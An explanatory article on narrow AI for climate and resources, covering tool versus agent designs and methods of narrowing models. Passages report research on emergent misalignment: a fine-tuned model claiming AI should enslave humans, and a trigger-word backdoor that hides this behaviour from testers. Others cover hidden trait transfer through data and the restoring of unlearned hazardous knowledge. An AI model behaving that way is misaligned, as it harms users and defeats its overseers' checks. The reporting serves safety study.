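# Narrow AI for climate and resource problems, and how such tools come to do harm

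## What narrow AI is, and what is claimed for it

Narrow AI, or weak AI, is artificial intelligence that is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks. Standard examples are image-recognition software, chess programs and AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many unrelated tasks because its developers trained it on broad data. Narrow systems attract less attention, though they do much of the everyday work in speech recognition, image processing and ranking news feeds.

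Many jobs in climate and resource management look narrow in this sense. Forecasting tomorrow's wind at a turbine, finding a leak in a water main and estimating the yield of a wheat field are separate tasks, each with an answer that someone can check. Some researchers and campaigners therefore hold that AI built for such tasks could deliver most of what people want from AI on climate, energy, water and food, without general systems that act on their own.

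### Objectives, proxies and optimisation

An ordinary program is a list of instructions, whereas a neural network, the basis of almost all modern AI, is a very large set of numbers (the weights) that together turn an input into an output. Nobody writes those numbers by hand. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, explains how they are set, using the example of a network that labels images. The network takes in a picture and puts out a probability for each possible label. The developer defines a score that rises with the probability on the correct label. A training algorithm then calculates how small changes to the weights would affect the score, and shifts them in the direction that improves it most. If the network gave the correct label, "cat", a probability of 30 per cent on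 one pass, it might give 31 per cent on the next. Training repeats this step a huge number of times.

The score is the system's objective, the quantity that training makes as large or as small as possible. Optimisation is the search for whatever achieves that. It can happen during training, as a search over weights, and again during use, when the finished program searches over routes, schedules or molecules.

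An objective has to be something a computer can calculate, and what people care about can seldom be calculated directly. Developers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. A route planner might minimise travel time, which is easy to measure and usually goes along with a good journey. But drivers also care about avoiding flooded lanes, and people who live on a quiet street care about how many cars come down it. A planner that scores only travel time gives no weight to either concern. When success at an objective leaves people or the environment worse off overall, the result is called harmful optimisation. This can happen because the score leaves out something important, without any malice in the machine.

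### Four things that "narrow" can mean

People who call a system narrow may mean that its training data, competence, affordances or purpose is limited. These limits often occur together, but a system can have one without the others.

A model of one river, trained only on that river's gauge readings, has narrow training data and will normally have narrow competence. But a system with narrow competence need not have narrow training data. Driving is nominally a single task, and Aguirre notes in the chapter *Engineering the future* that relatively small AI systems can do it fairly reliably. He adds that a system needs extensive knowledge of the real world to reach the reliability that a safety-critical task demands. A developer who wants a car that only drives may therefore have to train it on very broad data. Training a system on a single task does not make it narrow either. Language models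 begin by learning only to predict text, and some people call them narrow for that reason. Aguirre considers this misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting system is general.

Competence is what a system can do, regardless of what anyone wants from it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beats the best human players at Go and can do nothing else. How narrow a system's competence is does not determine how much it can change in the world. An automated bidder at an auction, for example, has one small skill but can spend its owner's money.

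That power depends on affordances, the actions a system is physically or digitally able to take. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 software tools that AI agents can call on. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The study separates tools that only let an agent observe from tools that let it act, and tools for constrained environments from tools for unconstrained ones. A tool that only transfers a cryptocurrency widens an agent's range of action somewhat, while one that permits direct action in an unconstrained environment widens it most. A large language model with read-only connections therefore has broad competence but narrow affordances. It can discuss almost anything but directly alter very little, although a person who reads its answer may act on it.

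Finally, purpose is the job people give a system. Suppose a water company puts a general language model on its website and instructs it to answer only questions about bills. The purpose is narrow, but the model's weights are unchanged, so it can still write computer code or explain organic chemistry. Conversely, a classifier that finds trees in satellite images is narrow in data and competence, but it can serve a forest-protection agency or a logging firm equally well.

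Some of these limits are easier to remove than others. Widening a system's competence usually means retraining it, but widening its affordances may take only a new software connection, and widening its purpose may take only an edit to one line of instructions. Laws that single out general-purpose models define them by competence, which leaves the other limits to whoever runs the system.

### Tool and agent

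A separate distinction concerns what happens after a system has found its answer. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed it in a 2011 exchange with the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and restated it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, credits him with coining the term "tool AI".

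*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of the critique, starts with the example of Google Maps. The software scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can print that route, send it to a phone, or change the settings to see another. The software does not drive the car, and it has no goal that misleading the user about the route would serve.

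Karnofsky turned this into a pair of two-step programs. Let D be the data a system already has, and P the parameter it scores actions by. In both programs the first step is the same:

a* = the action a with the highest value of P, given D

A tool then reports a* to the user, with its likely consequences and the other actions that score well, whereas an agent executes a*. Wherever programmers can isolate the step that computes a*, they can choose whether the software reports the result or acts on it. Karnofsky believed that they could do this with most or all modern software. IBM's Watson answered by itself when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have displayed its leading candidate answers with a score beside each. In Karnofsky's account, a tool also treats D as fixed and, if more data would help, recommends collecting it. Once experience has shown that particular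 steps work, people can stop reviewing them, one field at a time.

Karnofsky argued that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, could run as a tool. "Tool" and "narrow" are therefore independent labels. Google Maps is a narrow tool, the auction bidder is a narrow agent, and a chat model that only answers questions is a general tool.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, had already argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, since it must choose which knowledge to acquire and pick one answer from a vast number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed to existing software, which searches and ranks without pursuing any further goal. He is clearly right about a route planner. It is harder to say whether he would be right about a system that plans its own research, but that question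 does not affect bounded tools for energy or water.

A reader's joke beneath the repost is more relevant to such tools. It describes a program that computes the best plan for peace on earth, reports it, and waits for somebody to press Enter; two years later only crickets are left. Reporting protects people only if they can judge what the tool reports, and a grid operator may be unable to judge a schedule for ten thousand devices. Other readers doubted that tools would remain tools, as did the essayist Gwern Branwen. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* summarizes his reply as saying that agents would be more capable and worth more money. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to gain power over rivals, and he proposed using security to stop people from launching unsafe ones.

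### Aguirre's three properties

Later writers considered the overall design of advanced AI rather than single programs. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of very capable AI had typically pictured a mind inside a goal-directed agent. He described general intelligence instead as a comprehensive set of AI services. Aguirre draws on that work in proposing to build large systems from separate parts that people can monitor.

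Aguirre's scheme uses three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Each comes in degrees. He draws them as three overlapping circles and locates the great danger in the middle, where a system is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. In March 2025 he wrote that only humans combined all three. He wants governments to prevent companies from building machines that combine them.

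The least troublesome systems are strong in only one respect. His examples are the auction bidder (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (intelligent). Systems that combine two of these properties, such as an intelligent and general "oracle" that answers questions but takes no action, are more widely useful but riskier, and he expects managing them to take major effort. He does not describe systems that lack one or more of the three properties as safe, and compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger.

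Aguirre gives the name "Tool AI" to everything he would permit, which makes his usage wider than Karnofsky's. It takes in general oracles, coding assistants and even competent agents, provided that they are narrow and controllable. With all of these available, he argues, people can have "(almost) everything humanity wants" without AGI. He offers several reasons:

- People have barely begun to use the systems that exist. He cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought that the language models of the GPT-4 generation could by themselves power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth.
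- Some of the most capable systems are already narrow, among them those for recognising speech, generating images, playing games and making scientific predictions.
- Scientific progress does not require an artificial scientist. The world has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, and better instruments would let them work faster.
- Waiting loses little. If AGI has some benefit that nothing else can supply, humanity can collect it later, once someone knows how to build AGI safely.

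The word "almost" allows for real losses, and Aguirre lists many of them. Cures for disease will take longer to arrive. Narrow systems may fail on unusual cases or have weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. Tools will still displace large numbers of workers over years, and he thinks some form of basic income will probably be necessary. Users can strip the safeguards from a model once they have a copy, so he wants strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public. He also expects companies to use more AI to capture attention and manipulate customers, and says that society's record of controlling this "does not bode well". When asked whether people can manage such tools, he answers "a clear...maybe", and even that assumes tools about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025.

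The argument for waiting is harder to apply to the climate, because carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere while people wait. Waiting does little harm only if the permitted tools are cutting emissions in the meantime. Aguirre's examples come mostly from medicine, physics and games, and he does not work through a case in energy, water or food.

His position has since become a campaign. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. In the institute's May 2026 podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre argued for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, backed by legal liability and limits on access. The Foresight Institute, another nonprofit,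 included a future built on tool AI among the scenarios it published in August 2025, with Aguirre as a contributor.

### The claim in three parts

Applied to climate and resources, the case for narrow AI combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others were true.

**Feasibility** is the claim that developers can make a narrow system strong enough at its task. Aguirre holds that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to outperform people. The computation required can be modest. He puts AlphaFold's at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, given his figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. This approach depends on the score. Anyone can score a wind forecast by comparing it with the next day's wind, but a plan for sharing a river between two countries has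 no such test, and reasonable people would disagree about what to measure.

**Sufficiency** is the claim that such systems, taken together, can make a real difference to global problems. It does not follow from feasibility, because a tool can be the best in the world at a task that accounts for a tiny part of total emissions. Aguirre describes climate change as fundamentally a coordination problem, in which nearly everyone would gain from a change but any party that began it alone would lose out. He suggests that AI could help by modelling the parties' incentives and identifying possible solutions, but the parties would still have to agree. The claim is also more demanding for narrow AI alone than for the full range of systems Aguirre would permit, because that range includes general assistants and oracles that could supply part of the benefit.

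**Containment** is the claim that the systems stay with the purpose people built them for. There is a good argument that the software itself behaves this way. Aguirre compares narrow AI with conventional programs. A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it will not generally do anything except play chess. He also sees pressure against containment, because pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to raise the other two. For systems that act on their own, he asks for the kind of guarantee used for other safety-critical machines, which gives a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Such a guarantee covers what the system does, but not an owner who sets a different objective, a buyer who wants the same forecast for another end, or an operator who connects the output directly to the controls.

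## How a system is made narrow, and how well the limits hold

Developers can build a narrow system from scratch or narrow a general-purpose model. For language and code, most now start with a general model. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out that the best models for mathematics and programming can also discuss Roman history and home cooking, and that a model made for one domain is typically a general model with some extra training. The MIT researchers see advantages in smaller specialised networks, which would waste less computing and might have fewer dangerous abilities. Their experiments test how hard such networks are to make.

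The containment claim depends partly on whether an ability is absent from the network or only dormant. A little retraining may bring back a dormant ability, but anyone who wants one that the network never had, or has really lost, must do the work of building it.

### Training from scratch on task data

The most direct way to make a system narrow is to train a network from random weights on examples of one task. The trained network can do that task and little else, because its data covered nothing more. Developers make weather emulators this way, using records of past weather.

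A specialised network can also beat a larger general one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, needed a program to pick out the medical words in ordinary text. They first tried ModernBERT-large, a general language network with 395 million parameters (weights), which scored 0.794 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed words and false alarms. A network of 65 million parameters, trained from scratch on educational web pages, scored 0.808. A new design, more parameters and a training text that was half medical papers raised the score to 0.856. The medical papers accounted for only 0.004 of that gain, and even this specialised network learned from fairly broad text.

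Some skills are hard to learn alone because they build on simpler ones. Michaud and colleagues studied this with an artificial puzzle about parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Each example is a string of 0s and 1s. A few control bits at the front determine which of the remaining bits, the task bits, count. The network must answer 1 if the bits that count include an odd number of 1s, and 0 if the number is even. Suppose that there are three control bits, each tied to one block of three task bits, and that the task bits read 101 001 110:

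- With control bits 100, only the first block counts. It has two 1s, so the answer is 0.
- With control bits 010, only the second block counts. It has one 1, so the answer is 1.
- With control bits 001, only the third block counts. It has two 1s, so the answer is 0.
- With control bits 111, all nine task bits count. They include five 1s, so the answer is 1.

A puzzle with one control bit on is "atomic", and a puzzle with several on is "composite". A network that can already solve the atomic puzzles can combine their answers to solve the composite one. The three atomic answers above are 0, 1 and 0, which include a single 1, so the composite answer is 1. Otherwise, the network has to learn a rule about nine bits at once, with no indication of which bits belong to which control bit.

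The main experiment was larger, with 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit was tied to four task bits, so the composite puzzle depended on 16 bits. The researchers trained 40 networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, on equal shares of the four atomic puzzles and the composite one. Twenty-seven learned the composite puzzle within two billion examples, typically within the first 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the composite puzzle alone. None learned it within two billion examples, even though every example came from the target task.

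The successful networks had two hidden layers, the rows of neurons between input and output. One explanation is that the first layer computes the atomic answers and the second combines them. Only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer learned the composite puzzle from the mixed data, and they learned it more slowly. Widening the single layer to match the deeper network's parameter count did not help, and 16 of 40 succeeded.

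Parity is an extreme case, since mathematicians already knew that learning it becomes exponentially harder as the number of bits grows. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong the effect is in practice. They note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text, though Aguirre's caveat about safety-critical driving still applies. If a task is hard to learn, a developer could try adding examples of the simpler skills it depends on to the training data before turning to a general model.

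### Pruning a general model

Pruning starts with a trained general network and some examples of the task to keep. The developer deletes parts of the network, often whole neurons, and ends up with a smaller one. Michaud and colleagues chose what to delete by measuring how much each part mattered to the chosen task. For a group of weights g, such as all the weights into and out of one neuron, the pruning score is:

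s(g) = | E[L(θ)] − E[L(θ without g)] |

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, L for its error on an example (the loss), and E for the average over examples of the chosen task. The groups with the lowest scores go first. In a large model it would take too long to delete every neuron in turn and measure the effect, so the researchers estimated the score from the slope of the loss:

ŝ(g) = | Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ) × (−θᵢ) |, summed over the weights i in g

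One calculation of the slopes then serves for every group.

Pruning would be easy if a network kept each skill in its own neurons. To test this, the researchers trained small networks on two families of parity puzzles with no bits in common, then pruned them to keep the composite puzzle from one family. Accuracy dropped quickly as they removed neurons, but 1,000 steps of further training on that puzzle could restore it even after fairly heavy pruning. In many networks, though, a little training also revived some skill at the other family, which the pruning was supposed to remove. The degree of entanglement between the two skills varied with the random starting weights.

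A penalty called the group lasso helped to separate them. The researchers trained the network further on the puzzle they wanted to keep, but changed the objective to:

E[L(θ)] + λR(θ), where R(θ) = ‖θ₁‖ + ‖θ₂‖ + … + ‖θₙ‖

Each term ‖θₖ‖ is the size of one group of weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A group stops adding to R only when all its weights reach zero, so training shrinks whole neurons that the task doesn't need and concentrates the useful computation in the rest. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune more heavily, and they could not recover the unwanted puzzle at any level of pruning.

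They then compared the methods on more natural tasks, including recognising even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and classified all ten digits with 98.7 per cent accuracy. Each method had to produce a smaller network that reached 97 per cent on the even digits, and the researchers recorded how many neurons and training examples it needed. Pruning beat both distillation and training from scratch, whether the researchers used the group lasso or deleted low-scoring neurons and retrained. Pruning could also produce smaller networks that met the target, whereas the other methods did not reliably reach 97 per cent with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

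The other task was predicting the next piece of text in files of Python, a programming language. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, and trained what was left on Python files. For a given network size and amount of data, this gave much better predictions than training a new network from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama model. The comparison leaves out the training of the general model itself. On this task, plain pruning followed by recovery training matched the group lasso's results more efficiently.

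Careful targeting also mattered little. Deleting parts of the Llama model at random did more damage at first than deleting the lowest-scoring parts, but the gap closed with recovery training. In one comparison, the targeted version regained the original model's loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps, by which point the randomly pruned version had a loss of 1.301. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model does not have a set of "Python" neurons separate from the rest, or at least none that their score can identify. The qualification matters because the quick estimate tracked the true score well only for individual neurons, with a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale. For the other parts they pruned, the channels that carry information between layers, the correlation was only 0.05, so "targeted" pruning there may have been close to random already.

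For containment, the largest gap is in the testing. The researchers measured the pruned digit and Python networks only on even digits and Python, which they list as a limitation. They also say that a more sophisticated pruning method might do better. Their results show that pruning can efficiently preserve a wanted skill, but only the parity experiments tested whether the unwanted skills go away, and there the outcome depended on the penalty and on chance.

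### Distilling a general model

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher on a chosen set of inputs. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Distillation did worse than pruning in the comparisons above, but it has an advantage when the aim is to keep some of the teacher's abilities out of the student.

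*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small language model can appear to have lost a skill and still relearn it quickly. The researchers trained one model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, so that it seemed to have lost its Korean. When both models were then trained on some Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random starting weights to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

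The starting weights matter for another reason. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. When the teacher had broadly harmful tendencies, about 10 per cent of the student's answers to neutral questions were harmful, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the teacher's step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even after the researchers had filtered out wrong answers and any sign of ill intent.

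The transfer occurred only when teacher and student began from the same weights or from closely matched models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. If the two networks start out identical and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that imitates the teacher on any data does not move against the teacher's step, and almost always moves partly in the same direction. A company that distils a narrow model from a general one should therefore start the student with fresh weights, so that it does not inherit the general model's dormant skills or hidden traits, though it then has to learn everything from scratch.

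### Removing dangerous data before training

A developer may want a general model that lacks knowledge of one dangerous subject. Data filtering removes text about that subject from the ordinary training data before the model is trained. Developers of some biology models have likewise left out data on certain viruses.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They targeted knowledge related to biological weapons, using a public set of exam questions on relevant but fairly harmless biology as a proxy. In one version, any document with two or more terms from a keyword list went to a small classifier, which judged whether it was about the unwanted subject. This added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keywords caught,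 about 8 per cent of the main training documents.

The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but only at chance level on fill-in questions about the dangerous subject. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of data). The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

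O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the public collection they used cost its makers more than $200,000.

Filtering by document is also crude, because a page about farming may contain one paragraph on disease. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the loss of ability by estimating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, this was less than one seven-thousandth of the computing they had used, compared with about one-thirtieth when they filtered whole documents. Scores on two medical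 exams fell to around chance, and one model produced the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Ability in related areas of biology fell slightly, while ability in unrelated subjects did not fall. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, although Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

Another method tolerates such slips better by confining the unwanted knowledge to a part of the network that developers can delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined it. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a few of its neurons and other components for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For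 a sample of the other articles, the researchers switched those weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Once the division had formed, even unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved weights. In a separate test, the researchers treated Spanish as the unwanted subject and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as if it had seen fewer than one million Spanish tokens. The method needed 5 or 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability. All of these models were tiny by current standards. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the method to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. The extended method moves hazardous knowledge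 in an existing model into designated sub-networks, which a developer can then remove.

O'Brien and colleagues documented two further weaknesses of filtering. A filtered model can still use facts that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in front of each question, and a search tool could supply such passages automatically. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. The researchers suspect that a tendency doesn't depend on any particular fact, so removing documents cannot keep a model from acquiring it.

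### Unlearning afterwards

Unlearning is the corresponding treatment for a model that already exists. It adjusts the model's weights using a set of examples to forget and a set to retain. The simplest version minimises L(retain) − L(forget), which rewards errors on the unwanted material and penalises errors on the rest. A widely used alternative, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the network's internal activity towards a random direction whenever unwanted material appears. Both take far less computation than training a new model, and the resulting model can do badly enough on an ordinary test of the unwanted material to appear to have forgotten it.

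Unlearned knowledge is very easy to restore. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. The researchers concluded that unlearning mainly obscures knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which retraining recovered more than 88 per cent of the supposedly lost information. It adds that customers can undo unlearning by accident when they fine-tune the model for a harmless purpose.

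Shilov and colleagues compared several methods on their Wikipedia model. After RMU, 50 steps of retraining on biology restored its original performance. After they deleted the reserved weights, recovery took 350 steps, the same as for a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap, which widened as models grew. At their largest size, a model treated with RMU regained its medical ability with one-thirteenth of the tokens needed by a model trained on filtered text.

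Distillation offers a partial remedy. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then distilled it into a student with random weights, which proved much slower to relearn the unwanted skill. To save computing, they also tried a student that was a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

In this formula, θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β is the scale of the noise, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the original). More damage removes more of the old skill but takes more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing and required labels on only 0.01 per cent of the training data. In arithmetic, the version that began with RMU did less well, because RMU had already damaged skills worth keeping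 and the student model learned from that damaged teacher.

### Fine-tuning on one task

The most common way to specialise a language model is to fine-tune a general model on examples of a particular job. This removes nothing from the model. It usually makes the model better at that job, and most people would expect the rest of its behaviour to stay roughly the same.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) showed that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour well outside that task. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated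 to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did this 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. With the later GPT-4.1, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour at odds with what the developers and users intend.

Their control experiments suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, say for a class on security. A model fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but did not become broadly hostile, while the insecure-code model mostly went on refusing them. Fine-tuning on sequences of numbers with sinister associations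 could also produce the effect, most strongly when the test questions resembled the training examples in format. In one variant the bad behaviour appeared only when a trigger word was present, so a buyer who did not know the word could test the model and find nothing wrong.

Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. In most cases the model mastered its task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90 per cent of task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would be enough, because in their runs the model was still improving at its task as the misalignment grew. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule and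 found no strong run that was less misaligned at an equal or lower training loss. The three findings are compatible if avoiding misalignment means giving up some task performance. Developers can often avoid the problem by accepting a slightly worse specialist, but may not if they insist on the last few per cent of performance.

Differences in measurement also account for some of the disagreement. Many studies use fewer than ten test questions and ask another language model to grade the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. The test counts only behaviour outside the subject of the fine-tuning, so bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice does not qualify. The researchers also check that the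 model has not simply become incompetent. Across eight open models and 13 sets of training data, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what a specialised model might do.

It is still unclear why fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. Some researchers think it strengthens a harmful "persona" already in the model, others emphasize the intent implied by the data, and others point to the training process. Known remedies reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions one that adds a Kullback–Leibler penalty, of the kind used in distillation, to the fine-tuning objective to discourage broad misalignment.

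Most companies that specialise a model will not train it on sabotage. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same prompts with good answers, they saw almost no misalignment, which should reassure a utility that trains a model on sound maintenance advice. A utility whose records contain years of bad advice has more reason to worry, because training on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance has produced misalignment in other studies. The fine-tuned model keeps nearly all of its general abilities whatever the data.

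### Restricting affordances

The last way to narrow a system is to limit what it can access, without changing its weights. The developer can use a model of any breadth, and decides which data it may read, which tools it may call and whether its output goes to a person or to a machine. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a predictor with no goals of its own is also meant to separate answers from actions. Restricting access takes almost no effort and, unlike unlearning, does not require finding a skill inside a network.

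A limit set by the software around a model holds only as long as somebody controls that software. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withhold a search tool, monitor requests and cut off a customer. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and connect it to whatever they like, and the company cannot recall the copies.

Restrictions on tools and knowledge also depend on each other. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, giving a filtered model a passage containing the removed facts compensated for the filtering, so a filtered model with a search tool is less limited than its training data would suggest. The researchers add that a person with the same search tool could find the passage unaided, which reduces the harm the model can add. They also tested circuit breaking, a later adjustment that scrambles the model's internal processing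 of dangerous material. It stopped models from using the supplied passages, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from the dependence on supplied facts by offering everyone a filtered model and connecting a database of sensitive knowledge only for users it trusts.

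### Narrow competence or only a narrow purpose

Training from scratch on task data is the surest way to limit what a system can do, because the developer chooses what goes in and doesn't have to list everything to keep out. Distillation into a network with fresh weights is nearly as reliable if the examples cover only the task, although the evidence that unwanted skills don't transfer comes from small models. Pruning might also narrow a model, but until researchers test pruned language models outside the task they were pruned for, buyers should treat them as smaller general models.

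Data filtering and deletable weights, by contrast, produce a general model that lacks knowledge of particular subjects. The gap is fairly durable, but someone has to name the dangerous subjects in advance, and the model remains competent at everything else. These methods suit a short list of known hazards, such as biological weapons, but do little to stop the owner of a logistics model from using it for a different business.

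Unlearning, fine-tuning and written instructions narrow a model's purpose but leave its wider abilities in the weights. A later user can bring these out with modest effort or, after unlearning, by accident. An operator can make such a system safe to run by restricting what it can access and do, but someone else can run the same model without those restrictions.

Forecasting a wind farm's output or a river's flow is a numerical task with plentiful records, so developers can usually train a network for it from scratch. For tasks that need language, such as answering farmers' questions or reading planning documents, they will more often fine-tune a general model, and whether that model stays narrow will depend on the people who run it.

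## What narrow systems do for climate and resources

Narrow AI's clearest success in this field is weather forecasting, where records are plentiful and answers are easy to check. Other narrow systems find pollution in satellite images, control machinery or search for new materials. People have to act on the output of all these systems before it does any good, so a system can excel at its task and still achieve little.

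### Forecasting the weather

A conventional forecast begins with an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines observations with an earlier forecast. A supercomputer then applies the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how that state will change. A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, runs both kinds side by side. Its physics-based model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and its learned model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, explain how the centre trains it. The network takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours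 apart, and predicts the next one:

x(t + 6 hours) = f( x(t), x(t − 6 hours) )

Each snapshot records surface conditions and the temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at 13 levels of the atmosphere. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds its prediction back in as the newest snapshot. A ten-day forecast takes 40 such steps.

In the first phase of training, the network learns to predict single steps using ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, for the years 1979 to 2022. Training minimises a weighted average of squared errors. Most variables count about equally, but an error near the ground has five times the weight of one above roughly 12 kilometres. Small mistakes grow when a model runs on its own output, so a second phase trains the network on its own forecasts, from one step up to 12, or 72 hours. Training takes about three days on a supercomputer. The finished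 model produces a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. According to ECMWF (2025), each forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy that the physics model needs.

Nothing in such a network obliges it to respect physical law. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall. It also sometimes forecast more convective rain (the kind that falls from showers and thunderstorms) than total rain, which is impossible. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that turns negative rainfall into zero and treats convective rain as a fraction of the total:

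convective rain = (a number limited to between 0 and 1) × total rain

The change improved the rain forecasts more generally, possibly because the network no longer had to learn to output exactly zero on dry days. The model still has no rule that makes it conserve mass or energy.

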